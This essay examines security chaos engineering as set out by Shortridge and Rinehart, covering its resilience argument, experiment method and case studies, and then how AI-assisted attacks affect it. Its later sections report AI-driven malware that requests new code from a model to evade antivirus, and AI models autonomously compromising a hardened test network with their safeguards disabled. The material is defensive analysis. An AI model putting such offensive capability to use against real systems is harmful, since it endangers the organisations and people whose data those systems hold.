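# Kelly Shortridge's Security Chaos Engineering and its use for AI systems

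## The case for resilience over prevention

Security chaos engineering is an approach to computer security based on the expectation that systems will fail. Its practitioners try to limit the damage from failures, and they deliberately cause small ones under controlled conditions to learn how their systems actually behave. Its best-known advocates are Kelly Shortridge and Aaron Rinehart. Fastly, a company whose network delivers and protects websites, lists Shortridge as its Chief Product Officer. She has also been an investment banker and founded a security start-up. Rinehart began working on the subject as chief security architect of the American health company UnitedHealth Group, where he released ChaoSlingr, one of the first open-source tools to apply chaos engineering to security.

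Rinehart and Shortridge (2020), *Security Chaos Engineering*, a 90-page report from the technical publisher O'Reilly, set out guiding principles and included case studies from Capital One and Cardinal Health. Shortridge and Rinehart (2023), a book with the same title, ran to 428 pages. An early definition of the subject, in O'Reilly's *The Case for Security Chaos Engineering*, covered only experiments to find failed security controls, but by 2023 Shortridge was describing a change in how a whole organisation designs, runs and repairs its software.

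Shortridge and Rinehart draw on chaos engineering as Netflix practised it and on research into accidents and resilience in complex systems. When Netflix moved its service to rented cloud servers, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switched servers off at random so that every team had to build software that could survive the loss. In *Security Chaos Engineering*, a book-club interview, Shortridge and Rinehart (2022) name the researchers David Woods and Richard Cook, who studied how people keep hazardous systems working, and Sidney Dekker, who studied airline accidents. Shortridge came to these ideas through earthquakes. She recalls a geologist's remark that a building stands or falls whether or not anyone predicted the earthquake, and she thought at the time that security firms were spending far too much on prediction. Shortridge (2017), in *Red Pill of Resilience*, had already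 drawn on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who distinguished how quickly a system returns to its old state from how much disturbance it can absorb before it turns into something else.

The later work similarly distinguishes resilience, the ability of a system to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events, from robustness, the ability to withstand foreseen stresses without changing. Prevention is security work meant to stop an attack or error from succeeding. The system is socio-technical, meaning it includes both the machines and the people who build, run and repair them. Its adaptive capacity is how ready it is to change the way it works when conditions change.

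The 2020 report came out before large language models (LLMs) were in wide use. LLMs are AI models that are trained on text and produce text, code or instructions for tools. An agent is an LLM that can use tools to act as well as answer. Whether the approach suits LLMs and agents depends first on how well the argument holds for ordinary software.

### The argument and its premises

Shortridge's conference slides, *Watering the Roots of Resilience* (2023), begin with the claim that complex systems can be in so many states that prediction is impossible. In Software Engineering Radio's *Aaron Rinehart on Security Chaos Engineering* (2021), Rinehart gives the example of a healthcare application made of ten services. Each service probably has its own team and release schedule, and each runs in five to ten copies to handle the traffic, which makes 50 to 100 running parts. Older versions stay up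 because other services still need them, and newer versions run beside them during a release, so the total may double or triple. At UnitedHealth, two architects would bring him two different diagrams of the same application. Each diagram recorded a mental model, meaning a person's beliefs about how the system behaves, and such models are always incomplete.

The premise that prediction is impossible holds only for some kinds of prediction. Nobody can list the states of 200 interacting services, but an engineer can predict quite safely that a large C program will contain memory errors, without knowing where they are. The premise rules out a complete list of failures, and so any security programme that needs one.

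Shortridge then claims that failure is inevitable. *Experimenting with Failure*, the opening chapter of the 2020 O'Reilly report, gives examples of security failures, such as a service that still accepts revoked access keys or an intrusion detector that raises no alert during an intrusion. The chapter's two principles are that engineers should expect security controls to fail and prepare for it, and that they should put their effort into responding well to incidents instead of trying to avoid every one. The chapter also argues that prevention can make matters worse. If a town builds a flood barrier, people build more houses behind it, and the loss is greater when the barrier fails. The software equivalent is a fragile internal application that nobody repairs because it is behind a firewall.

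Prevention can be worthwhile even if failure is inevitable. Suppose a system faces 100 independent chances of failure in a year, each with a probability of 1%. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better prevention cuts each probability to 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure drops below 10%. Over enough years something will still go wrong, so Shortridge is right that a plan for failure is necessary.

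Shortridge's next premise is that software can adapt only a little by itself, and that humans step in when a machine process fails noticeably. When an interviewer suggested in 2022 that a well-built system should respond without them, she flatly disagreed. She said computers can often resolve uncertainty, which is a lack of information, but do badly with ambiguity, where the same information supports two readings and somebody has to judge which one fits. She qualified this with "at least yet", and it is the premise that progress in AI is most likely to weaken.

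The idea that people are the main source of adaptation also seems, at first, to conflict with something Shortridge said in a podcast interview, Screaming in the Cloud's *Creating A Resilient Security Strategy Through Chaos Engineering with Kelly Shortridge*. She said that security measures relying on human behaviour are going to fail. The 2023 book's chapter on development, O'Reilly's *Building and Delivering*, explains that people are very good at responding to something new but very bad at doing the same task identically a thousand times. So a designer should automate routine work and keep human attention for surprises, rather than relying on staff training to ensure that nobody ever clicks on a bad link.

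She concludes that effort should go into limiting impact and into learning. Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its impact. Prevention lowers the probability and resilience lowers the impact, and halving either one halves the expected loss. The better investment depends on how much each halving costs, which no general fact about complex systems can settle. The premises do give a reason to think that security teams have overspent on prevention. If they have assumed that prevention could be complete, they will have done little to limit impact, and the first improvements there should be cheap.

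### Five ingredients

Shortridge, in *The Basics of Software Resilience and Security Chaos Engineering*, a summary of the book, names five ingredients of resilience.

The first is to understand the system's critical functions, those it must keep performing under attack. The book's example is a service that processes payments and produces reports. Reports may earn more money than anything else the firm sells, but they can arrive late. Engineers should therefore build the service so that they can shut down reporting during an incident and keep payments running, an exercise the book calls deciding what to throw out of the airlock.

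The next item is the system's safe boundaries, the thresholds beyond which it fails. These can be hard to see. Suppose a cache, which stores ready answers to reduce the main server's work, handles 95% of requests. If half of the cache fails, the main server has to take 52.5% of requests instead of 5%. That is more than ten times its usual load, and the server may collapse even though nobody has changed it.

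Engineers must also observe interactions across space and time, because causes and effects in such systems can be far apart. An attacker may get in through a supplier's component and move to another part that the staff didn't know was connected.

The fourth ingredient is feedback loops and a learning culture. Attackers learn at once whether an attempt has worked, while defenders may wait months for an incident and then forget its lessons. *Security Chaos Engineering* recommends letting staff report mistakes without fear of blame and using chaos experiments to keep the lessons fresh. These experiments disturb a whole system in a planned way to test a stated hypothesis.

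The last ingredient is flexibility and willingness to change. In 2017 the credit-reporting agency Equifax suffered a breach through a known flaw in Apache Struts, a software framework. Equifax had left the flaw unpatched for four months, although its own policy required a patch within 48 hours. O'Reilly's chapter uses the case to show that a strict rule achieves little by itself. A firm that can release any change within hours can release a security fix just as fast, so it treats fast, automated delivery as a security measure.

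### MOVEit and Log4Shell

Two vulnerabilities offer a rough test. Log4Shell, made public in late 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker only had to get a certain string of text into a log to make the server fetch and run their code. The second flaw was in MOVEit, a product that organisations use to transfer files. It was a zero-day, meaning that attackers had it before its makers could offer a fix. In 2023 criminals used it to steal files for extortion.

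In a 2024 essay on Verizon's annual breach data, Shortridge contrasted the 1,567 breach notifications related to MOVEit with Log4j, which was mentioned in only 0.4% of incidents the year before. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws a similar contrast. Its analysts had expected a disaster from Log4j, but the disaster came a year later from MOVEit, a less famous product.

Shortridge credits the human part of the system for the famous Log4j flaw doing less harm than the one in MOVEit. Governments and companies mounted what SC Media describes as one of the largest coordinated responses ever to a vulnerability, and thousands of engineers dropped other work to find and patch Log4j. With MOVEit, the thieves had a head start, and everyone had much less time to adapt.

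The book suggests a further reason. To judge whether a vulnerability matters, it advises asking how easily an attacker can automate and scale the attack, and how many steps then remain to the attacker's goal. Ease of attack cannot explain the difference, since the book rates Log4Shell as highly automatable and notes that attackers were exploiting it at scale within 24 hours of the first published demonstration. The number of remaining steps might explain it, because an intruder who can run code on a server still has to find something worth taking, while a file-transfer product already holds valuable files.

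The MOVEit and Log4j figures are also hard to compare because one counts breach notifications and the other incidents. If each of the 1,567 MOVEit notifications stands for one incident, they amount to about 5% of the 30,458 incidents that Verizon analysed for its 2024 report, roughly thirteen times the Log4j share. But Log4j was counted only when analysts named it in a comments field, and Information Security Buzz points out that only 20.6% of incidents had any comments. If Log4j was involved equally often in the incidents without comments, its share would be nearer 2%, and the MOVEit share would be less than three times as large. Verizon also describes its report as exploratory and not as a test of causes, so Shortridge's explanation remains a reasonable hypothesis.

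Even if she is right, the case is slightly awkward evidence for resilience, because the engineers mostly patched in December 2021, and a patch applied before the attacker arrives is prevention. Their adaptive capacity was their ability to patch so much so quickly.

### Memory-safe languages

The choice of programming language blurs the line between the two strategies further. In C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent most of these errors by design. According to a 2019 presentation by Matt Miller of Microsoft, cited in the O'Reilly chapter, about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed and catalogued were memory errors of this kind. The chapter compares C to lead, a convenient material that slowly poisons its users,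 and urges teams to stop building with it.

Shortridge's hierarchy of safety measures puts eliminating hazards by design at the top, followed by less hazardous materials, guards, warnings, and finally rules and training. Eliminating hazards is prevention by any ordinary definition, yet she also calls it futile to try to stop failure from ever happening.

The two positions are compatible because she is attacking the hope of perfect prevention and the kind of prevention that someone must keep up every day, like a firewall rule or a warning about suspicious email. A safe language needs no such vigilance, removes a class of failure, and leaves fewer states to reason about. On this reading, "resilience over prevention" is a slightly misleading label for her view, because she prefers prevention built into the design to prevention added afterwards, and wants a plan for failure in either case. Rinehart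 is explicit that experiments do not replace any of the older methods. On Software Engineering Radio, he insists that firms still need penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and scans for faulty code.

Prevention sometimes takes less work than resilience, which is an objection to the whole programme. New software looks like such a case, because a team that starts in a memory-safe language avoids a long series of emergencies. For old software, prevention can take more work. The Cybersecurity Coalition, in comments published in Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Open Source Software Security Should Focus on Adoption of Memory Safe Programming*, warns that requiring teams to rewrite all existing code might do more harm than good, at least in the short term. The book recommends full rewrites only for smaller systems with thorough tests, and otherwise gradual replacement or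 a sandbox that confines the dangerous C code. Teams that use a sandbox accept that the code will fail and limit its blast radius, the most that a given failure can damage. The strategy that takes less work can therefore differ between two parts of one program.

### A ransomware budget

Shortridge draws on her background in finance to put a dollar value on the threat of ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment. Verizon's contributors on ransom negotiations report a median opening demand of 1.34% of the victim's revenue, or $1.34 million for a firm with $100 million in revenue. At a 4% chance of loss, the firm's expected loss is $53,600, far less than many firms of that size would expect to spend on the problem.

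The exercise is useful, if only because so few security budgets start from any estimate of loss. But the answer is too low. An expected loss is a mean, in which every loss counts according to its size. A median marks the middle case and stays the same whether the worst demand is 10% of revenue or 100%. Verizon gives enough of the spread to show the difference: 80% of demands fell between 0.13% and 8.30% of revenue. If the rest divide evenly between the two ends, one demand in ten is above 8.30%. Now put every demand at the lowest value its band allows:

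0.1 × 8.30% + 0.4 × 1.34% + 0.4 × 0.13% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 1.42%

Even this impossibly mild case has a mean above the median. A more realistic guess uses a lognormal curve, a common choice for losses that range from trivial to enormous. Fitted to Verizon's median and its 8.30% mark, the curve has a mean of about 3.7% of revenue, which raises the expected loss from $53,600 to nearly $150,000. The real tail could be heavier. Losses in complaints to the FBI about ransomware and other extortion are similarly lopsided, with a median of $46,000 and a range, covering 95% of cases, that extends above $1.1 million.

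Two of the inputs are also imprecise. The opening ransom demand differs from the victim's loss because victims bargain it down or refuse to pay, and because it leaves out the cost of idle staff and rebuilt systems. Multiplying the two inputs gives a yearly budget only if 4% is the firm's chance of loss in a year. If 4% is the share of attacks that end in a loss, the result must also be multiplied by the number of attacks expected in the year.

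This weakens the case for a small budget, but it does little damage to Shortridge's larger argument and in one respect supports it. When a few huge losses make up most of the expected cost, the most valuable measures are the ones she recommends, which keep a bad incident from becoming ruinous. Examples include isolated subsystems and backups that someone has tried to restore.

### The problem of measurement

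To compare such measures properly, a firm would need to know how much resilience each one adds, but Shortridge concedes that resilience cannot be measured directly. Shortridge and Rinehart observe that success in security is very hard to measure, and Shortridge blames this for the field's continued use of strategies that have not worked for decades. A sceptic could make the same criticism of resilience, and the 2023 book does not quantify it.

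Resilience is hard to reduce to a single score, partly because it depends on the system and the threat. Shortridge asks about "the resilience of what, to what?" rather than whether a system is resilient. A payment service may withstand a flood of traffic but be compromised with a stolen password. *Architecting and Designing*, the third chapter of the O'Reilly book, concludes that no single architecture is best for every system and that today's best design may become a hindrance later. A single score would also have to average over threats that nobody has thought of yet.

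Teams therefore have to rely on indirect signs of resilience. Shortridge suggests that a system's adaptive capacity may be eroding if it takes longer and longer to recover from ordinary disturbances. Teams can also record how quickly they notice a fault and whether enough people were on call to deal with it. These measures are better than nothing, but people learn to produce good figures. Shortridge herself complains that society likes to replace judgement with metrics and then games the metrics. For example, a team that rehearses the same six failures every quarter could become very fast at recovering from them without being any better prepared for a different one.

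On Software Engineering Radio, Rinehart gives another reason that real incidents make poor data. Engineers start timing an incident when somebody notices a problem, which may have been spreading for hours or weeks by then. When they cause the failure themselves, they know the minute it began.

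## How a security chaos experiment works

A chaos experiment needs a stated hypothesis because engineers won't learn much from a failure they cause themselves unless they say beforehand what they expect to happen.

### Tests, attacks and experiments

*Security Chaos Experiments*, a chapter of the 2023 O'Reilly book, describes testing as confirming a known outcome and experimentation as searching for new information. An ordinary software test might send traffic to a closed port (a port is a numbered channel for network connections) and check that the computer refuses it. In a chaos experiment, an engineer would open the port on purpose and see whether anybody noticed.

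A table in Shortridge's 2023 slides compares typical tests with chaos experiments. A typical test examines one component, leaves people out, looks for direct effects, and is used to detect and prevent failures. A chaos experiment covers the whole system, including the people who run it, follows effects several steps from their cause, and is used to learn from failure. In the open-port example, that means following the event from the firewall to the log, then to the alert, and then to the person who has to act on it.

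Shortridge contrasts tests and experiments a little too sharply. She describes tests as scripted and experiments as at least partly random, yet Rinehart's best-known experiment makes the same simple change every time. He also says on Software Engineering Radio that a team should keep repeating an experiment after the system passes it, as a regression test to check that later changes haven't broken anything. Experiments differ from tests mostly in how much the engineers watch and how much they learn the first time.

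A security chaos experiment usually makes one change, and that change usually reproduces a mistake. Penetration tests and red-team exercises instead imitate an attacker. A red team copies real attackers as closely as it can to see how well the organisation defends itself. Rinehart and Weidenhamer (2018) point out in *Purple testing and chaos engineering in security experimentation* that such an attack may involve hundreds or thousands of changes, so it is hard to tell afterwards which change set off which response. Firms also tend to hold these exercises monthly or yearly, though they may release new software several times a day.

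Rinehart and Weidenhamer justify the focus on mistakes with a 2017 study by the Ponemon Institute, which attributed 47% of data breaches to malicious attacks, 28% to human error and 25% to system glitches. These categories probably overlap, since attackers often get in through someone's mistake. In Arrested DevOps' *Security Chaos Engineering With Aaron Rinehart* (2020), Rinehart says most malicious code is badly written and depends on an easy opening, such as an open port or the password 1234. If he is right, a firm that catches its own mistakes will also stop many attacks. A red team is still the better check against a skilled attacker who doesn't need an easy opening.

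### From assumption to second run

A security chaos experiment starts with an assumption that engineers have stopped questioning. Shortridge looks for beliefs of the form "this will always be true". Her examples include the beliefs that messages on a certain port always come from logged-in users and that an alert will always fire if a malicious program appears. To choose which belief to test, Rinehart looks for the controls closest to the firm's most valuable assets and rereads old incident reports.

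The engineers should be confident that the assumption holds. If they expect the system to fail, they should fix it first. Even so, Rinehart says he has never seen a chaos experiment succeed the first time. He is not a neutral source, because he co-founded Verica, a company that built tools for such experiments. But even a much lower failure rate would mean that engineers' confidence is a poor guide to whether an assumption holds.

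Next, the team turns the assumption into a hypothesis with a measurable result. Netflix engineers write in an O'Reilly guide to chaos engineering that they judged the health of their service by how often customers pressed play, compared with the same time a week earlier. They usually hypothesized that a disturbance would not change this rate. A security hypothesis might instead be that a certain team will receive an alert within a minute.

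An experiment can reveal a fault that the team didn't suspect. In a 2022 interview with Shortridge and Rinehart, Shortridge recalled a breach, she thought at the US Census Bureau, where the logs hadn't been sent anywhere for about 18 months. The interviewer objected that nobody would know to look for such a fault. Shortridge replied that a team only needs to expect an alert, and that if none arrives, investigating why will lead the team to the logs.

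The team then limits the blast radius by starting in a test environment or with a tiny share of traffic, telling colleagues what is coming, and agreeing on a point at which to stop, such as 5% of requests failing. The first run usually happens on a game day, a session of two to four hours that brings together people who build, run and defend the application. Somebody injects the fault, and the group checks whether the controls responded, whether a person could understand the log entries, and whether the people on call had the right skills.

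If the hypothesis fails, the team changes the design and runs the same experiment again. Once the system passes, the team automates the experiment, because the next software release could undo the fix.

### The misconfigured port

*A new approach to security instrumentation* describes a company that had passed its payment-card audit, hired outside penetration testers every year and assumed that its systems were secure. The company's first experiment was to change port settings and see what happened. Rinehart's team did the same at UnitedHealth Group with a tool called ChaoSlingr, which opened closed ports or closed open ones on the company's servers in Amazon's cloud. Rinehart chose this fault partly because software engineers, network engineers and executives could all understand it.

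In *Security Precognition*, Rinehart (2020) gives the hypothesis that if someone introduced a misconfigured port, accidentally or maliciously, the company would immediately detect the change, block it and raise an alert.

The firewalls, which the team had trusted completely, caught and blocked only about 60% of the changes. The firewalls worked, but their settings had drifted apart between the company's commercial and non-commercial systems. A configuration-management tool, which cost the company very little and keeps servers' settings in line with a standard, caught and blocked every change.

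Rinehart had doubted that the company's home-made logging system would turn these events into an alert, but it did. The security team received the alert but couldn't tell which server it was about, because the network hid the server's real address. Rinehart estimates that tracing the server could take between 30 minutes and three hours. At his illustrative cost of $1 million per minute of downtime, the search alone would cost between $30 million and $180 million. The engineers fixed this by adding a line to the alert to identify the server.

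Rinehart's slides describe the alerting differently. In them, the port change triggered no alert, the log recorded it as a successful change, and the security team learned of it only from the configuration tool. In both versions, the hypothesis failed and a tool that nobody had counted on made up for the firewalls' shortcomings.

The 60% figure is approximate, and its precision depends on how many changes the team made. If the firewalls had caught six changes out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The hypothesis was that the firewalls would catch every change, so a single miss was enough to refute it. But the company would need a better estimate to decide how far to rely on its firewalls.

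### A parts database and a website

Shortridge's 2023 talk describes a manufacturer's database of physical parts that serves sites on both coasts of the United States. The experiment cut the replication that copies each change from the primary database to the West Coast. The hypothesis failed because the West Coast data centre kept answering requests with outdated records, so workers there could have relied on wrong information about parts.

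The engineers changed the design so that the West Coast data centre halts if its copy falls behind, because they preferred no answer to a wrong one. When they ran the experiment again, replication was faster than they expected, but no alert fired. The new safeguard could therefore have shut down a data centre without anyone knowing why. Without the second run, they might have discovered this during a real failure.

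Shortridge's *Chaotic Good* offers a much smaller experiment for firms that don't know where to begin. It tests the assumptions that a website's login pages require a cookie, a small piece of data by which a site recognises a visitor, and that they refuse requests from other websites. A short program on Fastly's network intercepts a visitor's request and makes two copies. It removes the cookie from one copy, marks the other as coming from a different site, and compares the responses to all three requests. The visitor sees only the normal response. If the copy without a cookie gets the same page as the original, the site apparently doesn't require one.

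The comparison can pass a page that ignores cookies, because the program treats any difference between the two responses as evidence that the page requires one. For example, a page that displays the time would pass because its response changes with every request. Sending the original request twice would expose the problem, since the responses would differ even though the requests were identical.

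This is closer to a test than to a chaos experiment by the standards of Shortridge's own table, since it checks one component and involves no people. She recommends it mainly because a team can use it for practice and run it continuously as the site changes.

### Decision trees

Shortridge uses decision trees to record what a team believes and learns. Each tree shows an attacker's possible moves and the defences against them. Suppose an attacker wants customer records and finds a server with an open port. The firewall should block the connection. If it doesn't, the configuration tool should close the port, and if that fails too, an alert should prompt someone to investigate. A team can draw this branch as its hypothesis before an experiment and correct it afterwards. After Rinehart's experiment, the corrected branch would show that the firewall often fails and that nobody can act quickly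 on the alert.

The same branch shows why the defences need testing together. Suppose the firewall misses 40% of port changes and the configuration tool misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 2% of changes (0.4 × 0.05) get past both. If both tools fail on the same neglected servers, the figure could be as high as 5%. Testing each tool separately can't distinguish these cases.

Shortridge advises starting with the attacker's easiest branches, including those everyone considers solved, because an attacker has little reason to try anything difficult while an easy route is open. As the team gains confidence, it moves on to harder branches, although she concedes it may never reach the hardest ones if the system keeps changing.

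The easiest branch depends on the attacker. Schneier on Security's *Attack Trees*, which describes a similar diagram, notes that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe anyone. A firm that mainly faces ordinary criminals can reasonably leave the hardest branches for later, though a defence ministry would be unwise to do so.

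After a real incident, the team can also use the tree to check whether the attacker followed one of the branches, which of the attacker's moves were missing from the tree, and whether any defence helped unexpectedly.

### Harm in production

The Netflix engineers prefer to experiment in production, the live system that customers use. A test copy lacks the real data, unpredictable users and outside services that cause many surprises. *Production Security in SCE*, a chapter of O'Reilly's 2020 report, acknowledges that most teams will want to start in a development or staging environment, where software runs before release.

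An experiment in production can cause the damage it is meant to help prevent. The Netflix engineers admit in their O'Reilly guide that some of their experiments spread to more users than they had intended, and that they had to make emergency stops. They also note that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps.

An experiment in staging can also disrupt production. Rinehart describes a bank that refused to experiment in production because real money was at stake. Its engineers shut down part of a messaging system in staging instead. Production went down too, because of a forgotten connection between the two environments, but everyone who could repair it was already in the room.

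Any team can make the bank's mistake, because it estimates the blast radius from the same incomplete mental model that the experiment is supposed to test. It therefore needs precautions that still work when the estimate is wrong. Netflix began with a few test devices, then spread the fault thinly over a small share of traffic, then concentrated it on particular machines, and finally exposed everyone. Its engineers ran the experiments during office hours and had a button that stopped them immediately.

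Even Shortridge's website experiment has some risk. The published program makes the visitor wait for all three responses, and if a form does not need a cookie, the copied request could submit it a second time. Opening a port is more dangerous because real attackers can use it too. A team can reduce that risk by choosing a server that holds nothing valuable and closing the port automatically after a few minutes.

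With such precautions, the case for experimenting on ordinary business software is strong, because a small failure under supervision usually does less harm than a large one at night. The case is much weaker where even a small failure could kill someone. The Netflix engineers themselves rule out interfering with the sensors of self-driving cars while passengers are inside.

### How much a pass is worth

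Passing an experiment shows only that one hypothesis held under one kind of disturbance on one day. Rinehart says that a pass gives him confidence about the conditions he tried but doesn't mean he is fully covered. Repeating the experiment helps only up to a point. If a firewall catches all of 30 randomly chosen port changes, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. An attacker also doesn't choose servers at random and can keep looking until one fails.

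A team also can't try every fault. The Netflix engineers partly get around this by testing consequences instead of causes. If they make a service unavailable and customers hardly notice, they learn something about what would happen if bad code, overload or a wrong setting took it down. This works less well for security, because an intruder who controls a service may keep it running normally while using it to read other services' data. A team that has only practised losing the service will have learned little about that kind of attack.

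## What Shortridge has said about AI, and what AI-assisted attacks change

Shortridge has said little in public about AI. In 2022 she remarked that computers handle ambiguity badly, "at least yet". Her other comments are mainly a passage in a 2024 essay, a podcast conversation in April 2026 and a quotation in a product announcement in September 2026.

### A short record

The most definite passage is in Shortridge's 2024 essay on Verizon's breach data, under the heading "Attackers are not using GenAI" (generative AI, which produces text, images or code). She cited Verizon's study of criminal forums, which found just over 100 mentions of the technology alongside traditional types of attack over two years, and argued that attackers didn't need better tools. This fits her advice on decision trees, since a criminal who can get in with a stolen password gains little from a cleverer method.

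The forum count was weak evidence even then. It covered only what criminals discussed where researchers could read it, and someone who used a chatbot to tidy up a fraudulent email had no reason to mention it there.

In *The Joy of Unplugging Cables*, Hanselman (2026) interviewed Shortridge about designing security for failure. His summary lists "where LLMs fit (and don't fit) in security workflows" among the topics but doesn't give her reasons. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, re-released the conversation in June as ACM ByteCast's *Kelly Shortridge* (2026). According to that episode's summary, she argues that organisations should prioritise adaptability, redundancy and recovery over prevention, so her general position had not changed.

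In September, Fastly (2026) announced new AI products and quoted Shortridge as saying that businesses need "control in production, at runtime" to adopt coding agents and AI features without eroding their resilience. Her statement was about firms' own use of AI and did not mention attackers.

Shortridge has claimed that attackers do not use AI, and has recommended that defenders build for resilience whatever attackers use. The recommendation doesn't depend on the claim, because a tested backup restores the same files whether a person or an AI agent deleted them.

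### AI in attackers' hands

The factual claim is out of date. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, says that attackers moved from experimenting with AI to full operational use during 2025. They now have tools that rewrite code as they go and agents that move through a victim's systems with little human oversight. The internet security engineer Eric Rescorla similarly writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyber attacks.

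Some of the malware is less capable than its description suggests. Google Cloud analysed PROMPTFLUX, whose "Thinking Robot" module periodically requests new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software. Its author set it to use the latest stable version of Gemini, so the malware would have improved whenever Google improved the model. But several features were unfinished, and the program could not yet compromise a network or device. It also relied on an access key written into its code, so Google could easily cut it off.

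Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Some headlines wrongly presented this figure as the share of breaches that used AI, but attackers can exploit vulnerabilities with or without it. The figure matters to the argument because AI is now good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Shortridge's point that attackers don't need AI has held up better than her claim about their use of it. Mandiant finds that the most pressing risks from firms' hurried adoption of AI are usually more basic than novel attacks such as model theft. Attackers can also move very fast without obvious help from AI, as one of Shortridge's posts illustrates.

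In *Fastly's Proactive Protection for React2Shell* (December 2025), Shortridge described a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable server with a single request, without logging in. Someone published a working demonstration at about 9 p.m. GMT on 4 December. Fastly's firewall had seen a small peak of 2,112 suspicious requests earlier that evening, and by 11 p.m. the hourly count was 36,792. Over the next 24 hours the volume rose by a further 2,775%. Shortridge does not attribute the surge to AI, and the public demonstration and ordinary scanning software could together explain it.

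### More flaws than fixes

AI strengthens the case for resilience by finding flaws faster than people repair them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could secure their software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers a critical review of the results by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed.

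The share will probably rise, since maintainers may have received some of the reports only recently. But a backlog grows as long as reports arrive faster than maintainers can fix the flaws. If a volunteer project can fix ten flaws a week and receives reports of 50, it falls behind by more than 2,000 in a year. Its users have to run software with known flaws, so limiting what an intruder can do by exploiting a flaw becomes more valuable.

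Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. A firm could get most of the benefit of patching everything by patching only those 1,400 or so, but it would have to know in advance which ones they were. If the share has held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

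Governments have responded by demanding faster patching. Sophos (2026), a security vendor, reports that exploitation is speeding up more quickly than patching. It cites a June 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that cut the deadline for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days.

A patching deadline can't protect a firm from attacks that begin before the patch is released. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws that let outsiders run code on a server without logging in. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days earlier. Once the patches were out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package, and how to tell that it had been installed. A firm that always patched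 within three days would still have been exposed for up to a week. Whether or not the attacker used AI, the firm's best protection in the first four days was a design in which a compromised web server could not reach much else.

### A hardened network without defenders

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The Institute hardened this one and planted no way to break in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the Institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

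The result is good evidence that prevention fails against a capable attacker, though the test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

The test is much poorer evidence about resilience. The network had no active defenders to receive an alert, disconnect a server or restore a backup, so the test did not measure response. A version with a security team on duty could record when the first alert fired, when somebody acted on it, and how far the model had got by then. Rinehart takes these measurements when he opens a port.

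The cost of the attack may matter as much as its success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt. A criminal who collected $134,000, a tenth of the median opening ransom demand for a firm with $100 million in revenue, could pay for about 800 attempts. This ignores the expense of getting in, negotiating and laundering the money, but it suggests that the computing cost will deter hardly anyone.

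Shortridge's advice to start with the easiest branches of a decision tree is weaker when attackers can buy expertise cheaply. A hard branch used to require scarce, expensive experts. If an AI agent can explore it for a few hundred dollars, even a firm that faces only ordinary criminals can no longer safely leave it for later. The easy branches should still come first, but the team has less time before it needs to deal with the hard ones.

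### How much time is left to respond

Practitioners disagree about how much attacks at "machine speed" change a defender's job. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), an industry association's guide for heads of security, argues that AI is drastically shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. It says traditional patching has limits and recommends responding at machine speed. Mandiant agrees that the speed and scale of attacks now demand a different defensive strategy. Shortridge still emphasises recovery, as well as cooperation between the people who secure software and those who run it. The Alliance also presents its programme as a way to build resilience, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people can still do the adapting.

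A faster attacker can finish before staff respond. Suppose an intruder sets off an alert on entry and then needs five more steps to reach the customer records, while staff take two hours to find the right server and cut it off. An intruder who takes an hour a step has completed only two steps by then. An AI agent that takes five minutes a step reaches the records after 25 minutes, so the staff are 95 minutes late. They would still be 35 minutes late if they halved their response time.

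Faster attacks are a serious problem for the part of Shortridge's argument that relies on people adapting. More incidents will resemble MOVEit, which left little time to adapt, and fewer will resemble Log4Shell.

Other resilience measures, such as isolating a database or keeping backups out of an attacker's reach, don't depend on anybody's reaction time. Attackers can't defeat these measures through speed alone, though the Institute's test suggests that a capable model may find a way through some of them. The sensible response is to shift effort towards limits built into the design and rely less on somebody noticing an attack in time. Shortridge's hierarchy of safety measures already ranks design limits higher.

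The machine-speed argument can also be overstated. A theft of data may take minutes, but a firm that detects it too late to stop it can still reduce the harm over the following weeks by replacing stolen passwords, warning customers and rebuilding systems. Shortridge has always counted recovery as part of resilience.

### Virtual patches and a commercial interest

One way to gain time is a virtual patch, a firewall rule that blocks requests resembling a known attack while the application behind it remains flawed. Shortridge recommended one against React2Shell, and her October 2026 post for Fastly covers virtual patching for the PHP flaws. She presented this preventive measure as a stopgap to give customers "breathing room to patch", told them to update their software urgently, and warned that anyone who had done neither should assume their systems might be compromised. The same post also describes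 a resilience measure, in which Fastly confines each customer's code in a sandbox so that one compromised customer cannot infect another.

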